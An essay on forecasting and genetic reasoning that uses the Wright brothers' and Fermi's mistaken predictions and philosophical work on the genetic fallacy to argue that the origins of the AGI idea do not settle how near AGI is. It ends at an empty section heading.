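# Why the history of an idea's origins does not settle how close a field is to its goal

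## What people expected and how near the goal is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, though exact definitions differ. Researchers have been predicting it since the 1950s, and people who argue about how near it is often cite failed promises, founders who foresaw it, or the odd places where the idea first caught on. These arguments confuse two questions. The historical question is what people believed or expected about a technology at some earlier time, and why. The present question is how much work remains before the technology reaches its goal. The two answers can differ greatly, as they did in two well-documented cases from the early history of flight and nuclear energy.

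### Wilbur Wright in 1901

In July 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright took their second glider to the dunes near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. It had almost twice the wing area of the first, and its wings were curved to match the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer who died after a gliding crash in 1896. The glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. One glide reached 389 feet, and Octave Chanute, an engineer who had written a survey of the field, assured them that nobody had done better, but they went home in August thinking the experiments had failed.

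Wilbur's forecast from that summer survives in three versions. Accepting a gold medal at a banquet in Paris on 5 November 1908, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. *Great Aviation Quotes* gives the words, and NASA's *A Chronology* (2023) confirms the banquet and the medal. He also recalled, in a written account reproduced in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, predicting that "men would sometime fly, but that it would not be within our lifetime". The best-known version, a thousand years, is Orville's later recollection, though Time has printed it as Wilbur's own prediction. The two versions from Wilbur agree closely, since he was 34 that summer and would have been 84 fifty years later. But neither was recorded in 1901, so the figure of fifty years is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

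The brothers made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903, less than two and a half years after leaving Kitty Hawk in despair. The main obstacle turned out to be a wrong number, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes how they found it. They fixed a small curved wing and a flat plate upright on a bicycle wheel, mounted the wheel horizontally on the front of a bicycle, and rode through Dayton as fast as they could. By Lilienthal's figures, the forces on the two surfaces should have balanced and the wheel should have stayed still, but it turned. They then built a wind tunnel and formally tested 38 model wings.

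By mid-December 1901 the Wright brothers knew that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. The error was in Smeaton's coefficient, a multiplier in the equation for lift that an English engineer had worked out for windmills and that others had accepted for almost 150 years. It was too high, so it overstated the lift of any wing. The brothers also found that the curve of Lilienthal's wing was inefficient and that they had applied his tables to wings with different proportions from his. They designed their 1902 glider from the new figures and made between 700 and 1,000 glides with it, the longest over 622 feet.

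Wilbur's pessimism was reasonable. Few people knew more about flight, and the glider had produced too little lift. But he could infer only that something was wrong, not how long it would take to find the fault.

### Enrico Fermi in 1939

Fermi doubted whether a nuclear chain reaction could happen at all, and he gave no date for one. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, discovered that a uranium nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron. If each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons for more than one of them, on average, to split another nucleus, the process would sustain itself and grow. The physicist Leo Szilard had been looking for such a chain reaction since 1933 and had tried several elements without success. On 21 December 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent application on the idea. The discovery of fission, which revived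 the idea, is usually dated to the next day. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

Szilard told the story of Fermi's reply in recollections recorded some two decades later and preserved with his typescript *America 1938 through November 1940* (Szilard, 1960). He had asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Fermi, who had just arrived there, that fission probably emitted neutrons, that this might lead to a chain reaction and to bombs, and that physicists ought to keep the matter secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" of neutron emission and a chain reaction, which he put at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

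The anecdote now circulates in debates about AI with some of its detail missing. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, a companion to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, goes straight from Szilard's 1933 idea to Fermi's answer, and says Rabi asked whether chain reactions were "the real deal". In Szilard's own account, Fermi answered more than five years later, after the discovery of fission, and "Nuts!" was his reply to a message that included a plea for secrecy. In *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), the historian Spencer Weart also treats it as a reply about secrecy.

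Fermi did not dismiss the physics either. According to Weart, he thought it unlikely that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons. But he raised the possibility himself at a meeting in Washington on 26 January 1939, and within three days he was back at Columbia listing experiments to test it. His collaborator Herbert Anderson recalls that Fermi promised him they would be the first to make a chain reaction (*The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, Anderson, 1974).

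On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons, in an experiment that took one afternoon once they had the equipment. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5, regardless of whether one agreed with Fermi or Szilard. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

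A forecast may give a date, as Wilbur's did, or a probability, as Fermi's did, and the two have to be judged differently. Flight in 1903 proved Wilbur's estimate of fifty years wrong, but the neutrons detected in March 1939 did not prove Fermi's ten per cent wrong, because things with a probability of ten per cent should happen one time in ten. One would need many of Fermi's forecasts to learn whether his probabilities were any good.

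### Four combinations

Whether people expect an advance soon or late, it may come soon or late. The histories of flight and nuclear energy include examples of all four combinations, if "soon" and "late" are read loosely and in proportion to the forecast.

| | It came soon | It came late |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected soon** | July 1939: Szilard thinks large-scale nuclear energy is "at hand". The first chain reaction follows in December 1942. | About the start of 1906: three aviation enthusiasts in France expect the country to surpass the Wrights within three months. Two years later it has not. |
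| **Expected late** | 1901: Wilbur Wright expects no flight for fifty years. He and Orville fly in 1903. | 1913: H. G. Wells dates the key step towards atomic energy to 1933. The discovery of artificial radioactivity follows in 1934. |

The evidence for these cases varies in strength. Szilard's "at hand" is another recollection, and the 1942 reactor was a demonstration, not an industrial power supply. A competitor reported the boast from France, in the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* of 1 January 1908. The outcome is better documented, since NASA records that Wilbur set a new French record in September 1908 with a 39-minute flight. In the January letter he stood by his own prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Ten months later he told his Paris audience that the mistake of 1901 had made him stop predicting. Wells gave his date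 in a novel, *The World Set Free*, and its accuracy was probably partly luck.

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, is a better-known candidate for the cell that Wilbur occupies. In 1933, newspapers reported that he had called atomic energy on an industrial scale "moonshine". Wattenberg (1993) points out in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that Fermi's pile ran nine years later. But Rutherford gave no date, so his remark is harder to score.

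Since all four combinations occur, neither an early expectation nor a late one determines the outcome. But four chosen examples cannot show how often each combination occurs, which one would need to know before ignoring expectations altogether. If expectation and outcome agreed in nine forecasts out of ten, expectations would be a good guide, yet one could still illustrate the other two combinations with striking stories, which are the kind people retell.

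The missing figure is a base rate, which is how often something happens in comparable cases, before one considers the details of the case at hand. Finding it means collecting forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

### What kind of evidence answers each question

Evidence for a claim is anything one would be more likely to observe if the claim were true than if it were false. Evidence of what people expected comes from letters, speeches, patent files, newspaper articles and surveys of experts. Deciding between fifty years and a thousand meant comparing such sources and asking who was speaking and how long after the event. Evidence of how near the goal is comes from measuring what existing systems can do and what still stops them from doing more, such as the lift of a model wing or the number of neutrons released per fission.

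The same document can provide evidence of what people expected and of how near they were to their goal. On 5 January 1902, Wilbur Wright sent Octave Chanute the data sheets from the wind tunnel, with instructions for the computations. Chanute could use the letter to calculate a wing's lift, and a historian can use it to learn what the brothers believed that winter.

Measurement can also change how we interpret a long record of failure. Smithsonian Education reprints a passage in which the Wrights estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours gliding in five years of work. Five years without mastering flight makes the problem look very hard, but so little time in the air suggests that hardly anyone had practised.

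For AGI, the corresponding measurements are which tasks AI systems complete, how reliably and at what cost. Predicting a date from these measurements requires further assumptions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is one forecast that states them openly. Its target is more demanding than AGI in the plain sense above, because it includes physical work by robots, low cost and large-scale deployment. The paper lists ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. For example, it gives suitable algorithms 60 per cent, and running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker 16 per cent. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives a 0.4 per cent chance of reaching the target by 2043.

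They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and a critic can object that the method leaves out alternative routes to the goal. The inputs also date from 2023, and AI has advanced quickly since then. But readers can see which estimates they disagree with. Someone who puts the probability for running costs at 80 per cent and accepts the other estimates gets an overall probability of 2 per cent.

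The calculation uses some history, but the expectations of AI's founders are not among its ten factors. Its estimate of the risk of an economic depression starts from a base rate of about one every 200 years, or roughly 10 per cent over two decades, and halves it because a depression might not delay AGI past 2043.

### Three arguments from the record

The most common argument from history is that AGI has been promised before. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had encountered the argument that the field has repeatedly over-hyped itself, so today's projections are probably too optimistic. A stock example is the 1957 forecast by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The argument relies on the base rate of failed forecasts, so it assumes that today's forecasts belong in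 the same class as Simon's.

A field's founders can foresee its goal without knowing how far away it is. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic energy in 1913 without knowing of the neutron or of fission. Some people argue that reaching a goal is only a matter of time because the founders foresaw it, but this assumes that the founders also knew something about how long it would take.

A third argument is that the idea came from science fiction or fringe enthusiasts and deserves no more trust than the people who first held it. This kind of suspicion is old. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that his field had always been "on the border of respectability". The nuclear chain reaction also had a link to science fiction. Anderson gives Szilard's reading of Wells as the simple, if incomplete, explanation of how he came to invent it.

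Against all three, the claim here is that history does not settle how near the goal is. This is weaker than calling history irrelevant, which would mean that it should never change the odds one gives to a prediction. An outsider betting in August 1901 on the date of the first flight would have done well to give Wilbur's gloom some weight, because Wilbur had seen the glider perform and the outsider had not. By the middle of December, anyone with access to the wind-tunnel figures had much better evidence. A run of failed promises about AGI may likewise be a reason to lower the odds one gives to the next promise, by an amount that depends on how alike the cases are and on what else one knows. But the record does not settle the matter, because a person could know every prediction anyone ever made about AGI and still not know what today's systems are unable to do.

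## When the origin of a belief bears on its truth

Genetic reasoning means judging a belief true or false, or better or worse supported, by how people came to hold it. Someone reasons this way when they dismiss a forecast because it came from science fiction, or accept it because a field's founder made it. Such reasoning can be sound, although many logic textbooks, in warning against a genetic fallacy, leave the impression that it is always a mistake. For example, people trust a doctor's diagnosis over a stranger's guess because of how each of them arrived at it. Genetic reasoning is a fallacy only when the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true, and it is difficult to tell when that is so.

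### The name and the distinction behind it

In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* for *The Nation* and complained that Durant was guilty throughout of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation". Adler described the general error as replacing logic with psychology. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel included the fallacy in their 1934 textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*, and often get the credit for naming it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) quotes a passage in which they apply it to whole fields, where the mistake is to suppose that the history of a science, an art or a social institution can replace a logical analysis of its structure.

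Later textbooks apply the term "genetic fallacy" to single beliefs and disagree about its scope. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) reports that some count any verdict based on origins, favourable or unfavourable, while others count only attempts to discredit a belief. One author defines the fallacy as an attempt to prove a conclusion false by condemning its source, and explains that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability. Klement points out that if that explanation were right, arguing for a conclusion by praising its source would be just as bad.

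Philosophers usually explain what goes wrong using terms from Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Reichenbach observed that actual thinking is vague and skips steps, and that scientists put their reasoning in order when they present it to others. He placed how a mathematician finds a theorem in the context of discovery and how she presents the proof in the context of justification. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon later defined the genetic fallacy as treating items from the context of discovery as if they belonged to the context of justification.

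Reichenbach was writing in exile from Germany, and the distinction may have had a political point. Ward quotes the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that it implicitly denied any link between a scientist's being Jewish and the validity of his hypothesis. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that Reichenbach introduced the two contexts in passing, to separate the psychologist's task from the task of describing scientists' arguments. He did not set out to prove that origins never matter. On Aufrecht's reading, even the philosopher's task of criticising scientists' arguments falls outside his distinction.

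How someone came to accept a claim is a different question from whether the claim is justified, but answering one can help answer the other. White (2010) opens *You just believe that because* with his belief that Tom's baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

### Klement's argument schemes

Klement, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts, wrote out several forms of good genetic reasoning. In these, one premise is that a person believes something, another describes how the belief arose, and the conclusion is that the belief is true or that it is false.

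In the simplest scheme, the fact helped to cause the belief. A woman believes that the cat is on the mat because she sees it there, so her belief is true. This argument is deductively valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But it is nearly useless, because nobody can know that the cat's being on the mat caused her belief without already knowing that it is there.

A more useful scheme relies on the track record of the process that produced the belief. A reliable process yields true beliefs much more often than false ones, and Klement's example is good eyesight, used in broad daylight on a medium-sized object three to ten feet away. If the woman formed her belief this way, a person in another room can conclude that it is probably true without seeing the cat. The argument is strong but not valid, since good eyesight sometimes misleads. Klement also mentions, but leaves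 aside, the problem of how narrowly to describe the process. The woman's process can be described as looking, or as looking in daylight from six feet away, and the two have different track records. Similarly, a forecaster can be classed with all experts or only with those who made predictions of the same kind.

Both schemes have negative counterparts. In one of these, the fact that makes a belief false causes someone to hold it. Klement imagines mirrors arranged around a mat so that a cat lying under it appears to be on top, which causes a viewer to believe falsely that the cat is on the mat. Such set-ups are rare, and describing one requires knowing where the cat is.

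The other negative scheme requires an anti-reliable process, which yields false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement gives the example of teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. If the parents are usually right, a belief formed this way is probably false.

Klement adds a scheme for beliefs caused by some other fact that makes them likely to be true. For example, a man believes that his neighbours are at home because he can see a light in their window. People with a light on are usually at home, so he is probably right.

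Forecasts never fit the simplest case in this scheme, where the fact itself causes the belief, because an event that has not happened yet cannot have caused anyone to believe it will. A forecast can get support only from a process with a good record or from a present fact that makes the event likely. Wilbur Wright's 1901 forecast, for example, started from the poor lift of his glider.

### Reasoning from the best explanation

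People usually have to guess where a belief came from. Klement's remaining schemes for supporting a belief allow for this. They start from the fact that someone holds the belief, and infer that it is true if the best explanation for their holding it involves either the fact believed or a reliable process. He calls them self-referential abductive arguments, where abduction means inference to the best explanation.

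In 2002, Klement gave the example of a man who feels sure that the 2004 Summer Olympics will be in Athens but cannot remember how he learned it. The man knows that he does not become this sure of things by guessing. The best explanation is that he learned it from a newspaper or another reliable source, so he can trust the belief.

In the more ambitious version, the fact itself explains the belief. Most people believe that they perceive objects in space, and they agree closely about what those objects are. One could argue that the best explanation is that the objects exist and cause the beliefs. This is less circular than the argument about the cat because it starts from the beliefs rather than the objects. But it may be hard to show that this is the best explanation without assuming the conclusion. Klement sketches similar arguments for objective moral truths and for historical Christianity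 but endorses none of them.

A critic can attack an argument of this kind by offering a better explanation. If a philosopher defends a moral theory by arguing that its truth best explains her moral intuitions, a critic may answer that her culture or human evolution explains them better. Klement counts this answer as legitimate because the philosopher's own argument included a premise about where her intuitions came from. Out of context, the answer looks like the genetic fallacy, since it traces a moral view to the holder's background. Klement adds that the argument for the theory has failed, but the theory may still be true. Similarly, if someone cites the confidence of a field's pioneers as a reason for belief, it is fair to ask where that confidence came from.

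Klement considers the objection that some of his examples are ordinary inductions from experience, since the man may trust his belief about Athens because his strong convictions have usually turned out to be right. Klement replies that origins still matter, because the induction assumes that the same sort of process is at work this time, and further details can weaken it. Most men in business suits who walk into a convenience store buy something, but one who is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol probably will not. A mathematician whose proofs have usually been sound has good reason to trust her latest one, but less reason if she finished it in a hurry and under pressure to publish.

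### Discrediting and refuting

Klement thinks that genetic reasoning is much more likely to succeed in supporting a belief than in overturning it, because a process can be unreliable without being anti-reliable. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. Learning that a belief came from an eight-ball removes a reason to hold it but gives no reason to think it false. The same goes for wishful thinking, since the things people want to be true are sometimes true.

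The origin of a belief can often discredit it, by showing that its source gives it no support. Origins can refute a belief, by showing that it is false, only if the process that produced it was anti-reliable, meaning that it usually produces false beliefs. Such processes are rare, partly because a source cannot be consistently wrong about yes-or-no questions by accident. The rebellious teenagers are wrong so regularly only because their parents know the answers. Anyone who found such a source could use it as a guide by believing the opposite of what it indicated.

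In an extreme example from Ward, Jason believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because he hit his head as a child. The injury gives him no good reason for the belief, but the belief is still true, because 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. To conclude that he is wrong, a critic would need a further premise, such as that every belief caused by a childhood head injury is false, and Jason's belief is a counterexample to that premise. Changing "every" to "most" removes the contradiction, but someone would then have to research whether the weaker premise is true.

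### When the claim is very specific

The asymmetry is less tidy outside yes-or-no questions. A random answer to a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, but most interesting claims have many rivals. Klement discusses this briefly in a note about astrology. He calls trust in most astrologers' predictions merely unreliable, because they are vague enough to come true in many ways, such as the prediction that a new love will enter one's life. He classes trust in an astrologer's very detailed predictions as anti-reliable, because nearly all of them fail.

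Yet neither the detailed astrologer nor the vague one has any connection with the future. The detailed predictions fail more often because detailed claims are improbable unless something supports them.

A forecast that names a year works in the same way. Suppose engineers are certain that a bridge will need replacing within the next fifty years, and no year is more likely than another. Each year then has a 2 per cent chance. Fortune-tellers who name one of those years will be wrong 49 times out of 50, so their method is anti-reliable by Klement's definition. The bridge will probably not need replacing in the year a fortune-teller names, but that was just as probable before she named it. Discrediting her leaves the claim at its base rate of 2 per cent.

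The teenagers are different because their beliefs provide evidence. Learning that they reject a claim should make one more confident in it. One can tell the two situations apart by asking how probable the claim would be if nobody had ever made it. If that probability matches one's current estimate, the source has provided no evidence about the claim, however often such sources are wrong.

A critic who shows that a forecaster chose a year arbitrarily has good reason to doubt that year, but no reason to think the event will come later or never. Some claims also remain probable after their source is discredited. If the fortune-teller had said only that the bridge would need replacing within fifty years, exposing her as a fraud would leave that claim as certain as the engineers had made it. How likely a discredited claim is depends on the claim and the other evidence, not on how disreputable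 its source was.

### Defences of arguing from origins

Some philosophers think that textbooks have made people too reluctant to judge beliefs by their origins. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, argues this in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, published on the Blog of the APA. He accepts that some arguments from origins are bad. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places, he writes, and the tobacco industry was quick to bring this up when Western countries later considered their own bans. The argument fails because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and people would have found it without the Nazis. Likewise, someone who has the proof that there is no largest prime number can ignore whether he was drunk when he first believed it.

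But for many beliefs, Boudry argues, no such independent evidence exists, and their origin is often the most informative thing one can learn about them. People at a Ouija board rest their hands on a cup, which spells out messages letter by letter, although none of them feels they are steering it. Psychologists explain this by the ideomotor response, tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. The explanation does not strictly rule out spirits, but Boudry thinks it absurd to say that it leaves them as likely as before. He concedes that arguments from a belief's origin are never deductively valid, but he thinks the preoccupation with deductive validity is part of the problem.

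Another of Boudry's examples is a friend who claims that the CIA is tapping his phone. Boudry says you will stop taking the claim seriously if you learn that the friend suffers from persecutory delusions. Ward uses a very similar case to make nearly the opposite point. Paranoid schizophrenia makes a man called Andy believe that someone is closely monitoring all his daily activities, and a critic who knows the diagnosis concludes that the belief is false. Ward answers that the illness may well make monitoring more likely, since people who care about Andy would keep an eye on him. The critic's argument would be stronger if Andy had no close friends and nobody took much interest in his welfare.

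Both are right about their own case, because the claims differ. The CIA taps few people's phones, so once we discount the friend's word, the wiretap claim is very unlikely to be true. Andy's claim is broader and could be true in ordinary ways. Boudry's most persuasive examples, the wiretap and the spirits, are claims that most readers already found very improbable, which is why discrediting the source feels like refuting the claim. If a claim had an even chance of being true, the same discovery about its source would leave its truth uncertain.

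Boudry also applies his argument to religion. Some researchers think that evolution made human brains over-sensitive to signs of other agents, because missing a real enemy is more dangerous than a false alarm, and that belief in gods is a by-product. If so, he argues, the explanation also weakens some traditional arguments for God's existence, because it accounts for the intuitions they depend on, such as the impression that nature shows design. This extension is important because explaining only the belief would leave the arguments for it intact. But Boudry also says that cognitive science can explain why the belief is compelling "despite its falsity", which his argument does not establish. If we detect agents too readily, each detection is less trustworthy, but that doesn't show that any particular one is false.

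Ward defends a modest form of genealogical critique, his term for criticising a belief by exposing how it arose. This form gives reasons to doubt a premise on which someone is relying, or to think that nobody has justified it yet. He agrees that more ambitious critiques, which try to prove a claim false, usually fail. When a drug company pays for research and the results favour its product, the source of the funding gives readers a reason to check the methods and claims more carefully, though it does not show that the results are wrong. Ward insists that such criticism works case by case and cannot discredit a whole tradition of inquiry at once.

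### Irrelevant influences

If a belief's origin can count against it, almost everyone has cause to worry, because upbringing and schooling influence most of what people think. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic ones, which are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and the thought that he did so because he had gone to Oxford disturbed him.

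Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, tries to explain when learning the origin of a belief should lower a person's confidence in it. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. If every such influence made a belief irrational, hardly any beliefs would be rational. But ignoring them all would be absurd, since learning that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should lower your confidence that it is.

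To find the difference, Vavova imagines an experiment. You watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to explain that hidden cues in the video pushed half the participants towards a particular reading of the data. They will not tell you which half you were in. You cannot reassure yourself by reasoning that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have seen the video without the cues, because that reasoning assumes the belief in question is true. An experimenter who also believes that pet therapy works does not have this problem. She might have seen hidden cues somewhere too, but she has no evidence that she did, whereas you know there is a one in two chance that you did.

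On Vavova's view, an irrelevant influence matters when it is evidence of error. Her principle is that, to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken about something, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, you must revise your confidence accordingly, as far as you can. The size and even the direction of the change depend on how the influence worked. Even a participant who learned for certain that the cues had affected her would not have learned that pet therapy fails.

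White argued that such worries are really about disagreement, and that what should trouble Cohen is that intelligent people at Harvard thought otherwise. Vavova replies that a bias shared by everyone would be just as worrying even though nobody would disagree, as it would be if a dictator had brainwashed a whole population. She thinks Cohen probably did have reason to worry. He considered the two schools equally good, so if there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, something other than the truth was affecting what their students believed.

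Vavova's principle also limits Boudry's point about the proof concerning prime numbers. A proof makes its history irrelevant only if a person can trust her own judgement that it is sound, and someone who has just learned that somebody drugged her cannot. But she can ask a colleague to check the proof, or check it again herself when the drug has worn off. Yarandi (2023) argues that discovering an irrelevant influence often has this kind of practical importance. In what he calls grey cases, the discovery is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. Instead, it gives the person a reason to address the worry, such as by looking into the matter again.

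### A test for arguments from origin

A reader can assess an argument from origin by asking which process produced the belief, whether that process tracked the fact, and what other support the belief has. A process tracks a fact if it would have produced a different belief had the fact been different.

Wilbur Wright's observations were much better evidence of the glider's lift than of how much longer success would take, since a wrong coefficient and an obstacle that would take decades to overcome could have looked much the same in his tests. A critic who pointed this out in August 1901 would have removed most of the support for the fifty-year estimate. That would have left only whatever else people knew about flight at the time, and the critic would have had no grounds for predicting success in 1903.

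The H. G. Wells novel that helped inspire Leo Szilard's idea of a chain reaction could not have been evidence about whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons. The claim that it does had only the support physics could give it, which in January 1939 was not much. After the experiment that March, nobody needed to rely on the novel, so an objection to the idea's literary origin would not have weakened the claim.

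## Arguments against AGI from where the idea came from

Critics of AGI have traced the idea to a circle of enthusiasts, old hopes of salvation, the eugenics movement and corporate marketing. Its supporters can point to a more prestigious history that begins with Alan Turing. Much of the history on both sides is accurate, but critics in particular tend to mix it with other kinds of objections, some of which would hold wherever the idea came from.

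### How the term arose

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried mainly about assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Rival countries that had them could multiply their arsenals within days, and each would have a reason to strike first. He thought AI could cause the same trouble by automating arms production and warfare. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation, such as managing a mine or planning a battle.

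The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did more to spread the term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and brought the term there.

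If Goertzel had kept "Real AI", today's systems would have the same abilities. Gubrud's paper predicted that computers would match human brains for the same cost within a few decades, but he based this on extrapolating the growth of computing power. He also thought assemblers might arrive in the first decades of this century. Nobody has built one, while AI has advanced a great deal. Both predictions came from the same paper, so nobody could have used their origin to predict which technology would make more progress.

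### The critics' case

Will Douglas Heaven, who has reported on AI for more than a decade, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory in his MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025). He says a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, the promise of a better future for believers who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. He thinks AGI has just about all of these.

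Heaven also traces how the belief spread. Legg told him that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on "the lunatic fringe". Goertzel helped start an annual conference in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks AGI will almost certainly be a catastrophe, is credited with introducing the investor Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big backers. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made Yudkowsky's ideas acceptable to technology executives. A false belief could have become respectable in the same way. Heaven concedes that his analogy is imperfect and says the field's results are often jaw-dropping.

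The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's effects on society, asks how belief in AGI benefits the people who promote it. It describes AGI as a mythology that trumps every other consideration. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway, and the institute sees in this a hope that AGI will solve the problem. The institute also argues that the belief gives governments an excuse to leave present systems alone and leads people with technical skills to be treated as experts in fields they do not know. It considers asking whom the focus on AGI serves more urgent than arguing about definitions and dates.

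In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements concerned with transforming humanity, reasoning better or safeguarding the far future. Gebru and Torres find the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices still widespread in the movement to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead of AGI.

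Between them, these critics claim that believers in AGI have suspect motives and ancestors, that the concept is vague, that nothing could show the predictions wrong, and that the forecasters profit from their forecasts. Only the claims about ancestry, motive and profit are genetic arguments.

### What ancestry and motive can show

Suppose the critics are right about the idea's origins and its believers' motives, and people believe in AGI because they long for transcendence or because influential friends persuaded them. In Klement's terms, such influences are unreliable rather than anti-reliable, so the believers' conviction would not be evidence either way.

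Readers easily take more from the history than this. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) excerpts Heaven's article under a new headline that calls the fear "just another conspiracy theory". Heaven allowed that the believers might be right, but the word "soon" makes the new headline read as a judgment about timing.

Thelot openly draws a similar conclusion in *The AI Apocalypse*. Because warnings about AI resemble older prophecies of the end of the world, Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But any warning of mass death resembles an old prophecy, including accurate warnings about epidemics.

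Gebru and Torres reach a mainly moral conclusion, which does not depend on how close AGI is. If the people building AGI have inherited the values of eugenics, that is a reason to oppose them whether they will succeed in five years or never. That inheritance would be more alarming if they were close to succeeding.

The critics' history also leaves out some of the believers. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, warn that sceptics of AGI, including, they say, Heaven, Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Heaven's own article supports this. Goertzel told him that AGI began to seem more plausible to researchers in 2023, when the language model GPT-4 worked better than they had expected. Someone who changed her mind after testing a model has a reason for her belief, and Yudkowsky's social connections do not explain that reason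 away.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a direct reply to Torres, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders see what Silicon Valley's quarrelling factions have in common, but objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. Knowing where the ideas came from does not help anyone estimate how likely advanced AI is in the next century. This is a good reply, but Brennan then traces Torres's critique to a complete rejection of technological progress. This is also an argument from origins, and it does not show that the critique is wrong.

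Heaven suggested to David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who thought AGI was maybe five years away, that this sounded like an article of faith. Krueger replied that the real article of faith was that AGI won't happen. Goertzel, another believer, said that before every major technical achievement, such as human flight, wise pundits had explained why it was impossible. But pundits were right when they explained why perpetual motion was impossible. Both replies concern the psychology of doubters and give no reason to expect AGI in five years.

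The history of an idea can show that the people who hold it did not reach it independently. According to Heaven, many engineers at the top AI companies grew up reading and discussing Yudkowsky's views, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that Yudkowsky got many of them interested in AGI. Agreement among ten engineers on an estimate is impressive if they investigated separately, but it is worth little more than one opinion if they all got the estimate from the same website.

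Belief in a goal can also change how near the goal is, wherever the belief came from. Thiel's money helped to build DeepMind and OpenAI, and the AI Now Institute itself argues that talk of imminent AGI keeps investment flowing into computing power. If more computing power brings AGI closer, then so does the belief. The institute counters with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. That programme also relied on scaling up computing power and data, and it is now widely considered a failure. Heavy spending therefore doesn't guarantee success, but whether it is working this time depends on how much today's systems improve with more computing power, and that cannot be learned from the history of the belief.

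### Vague definitions and movable dates

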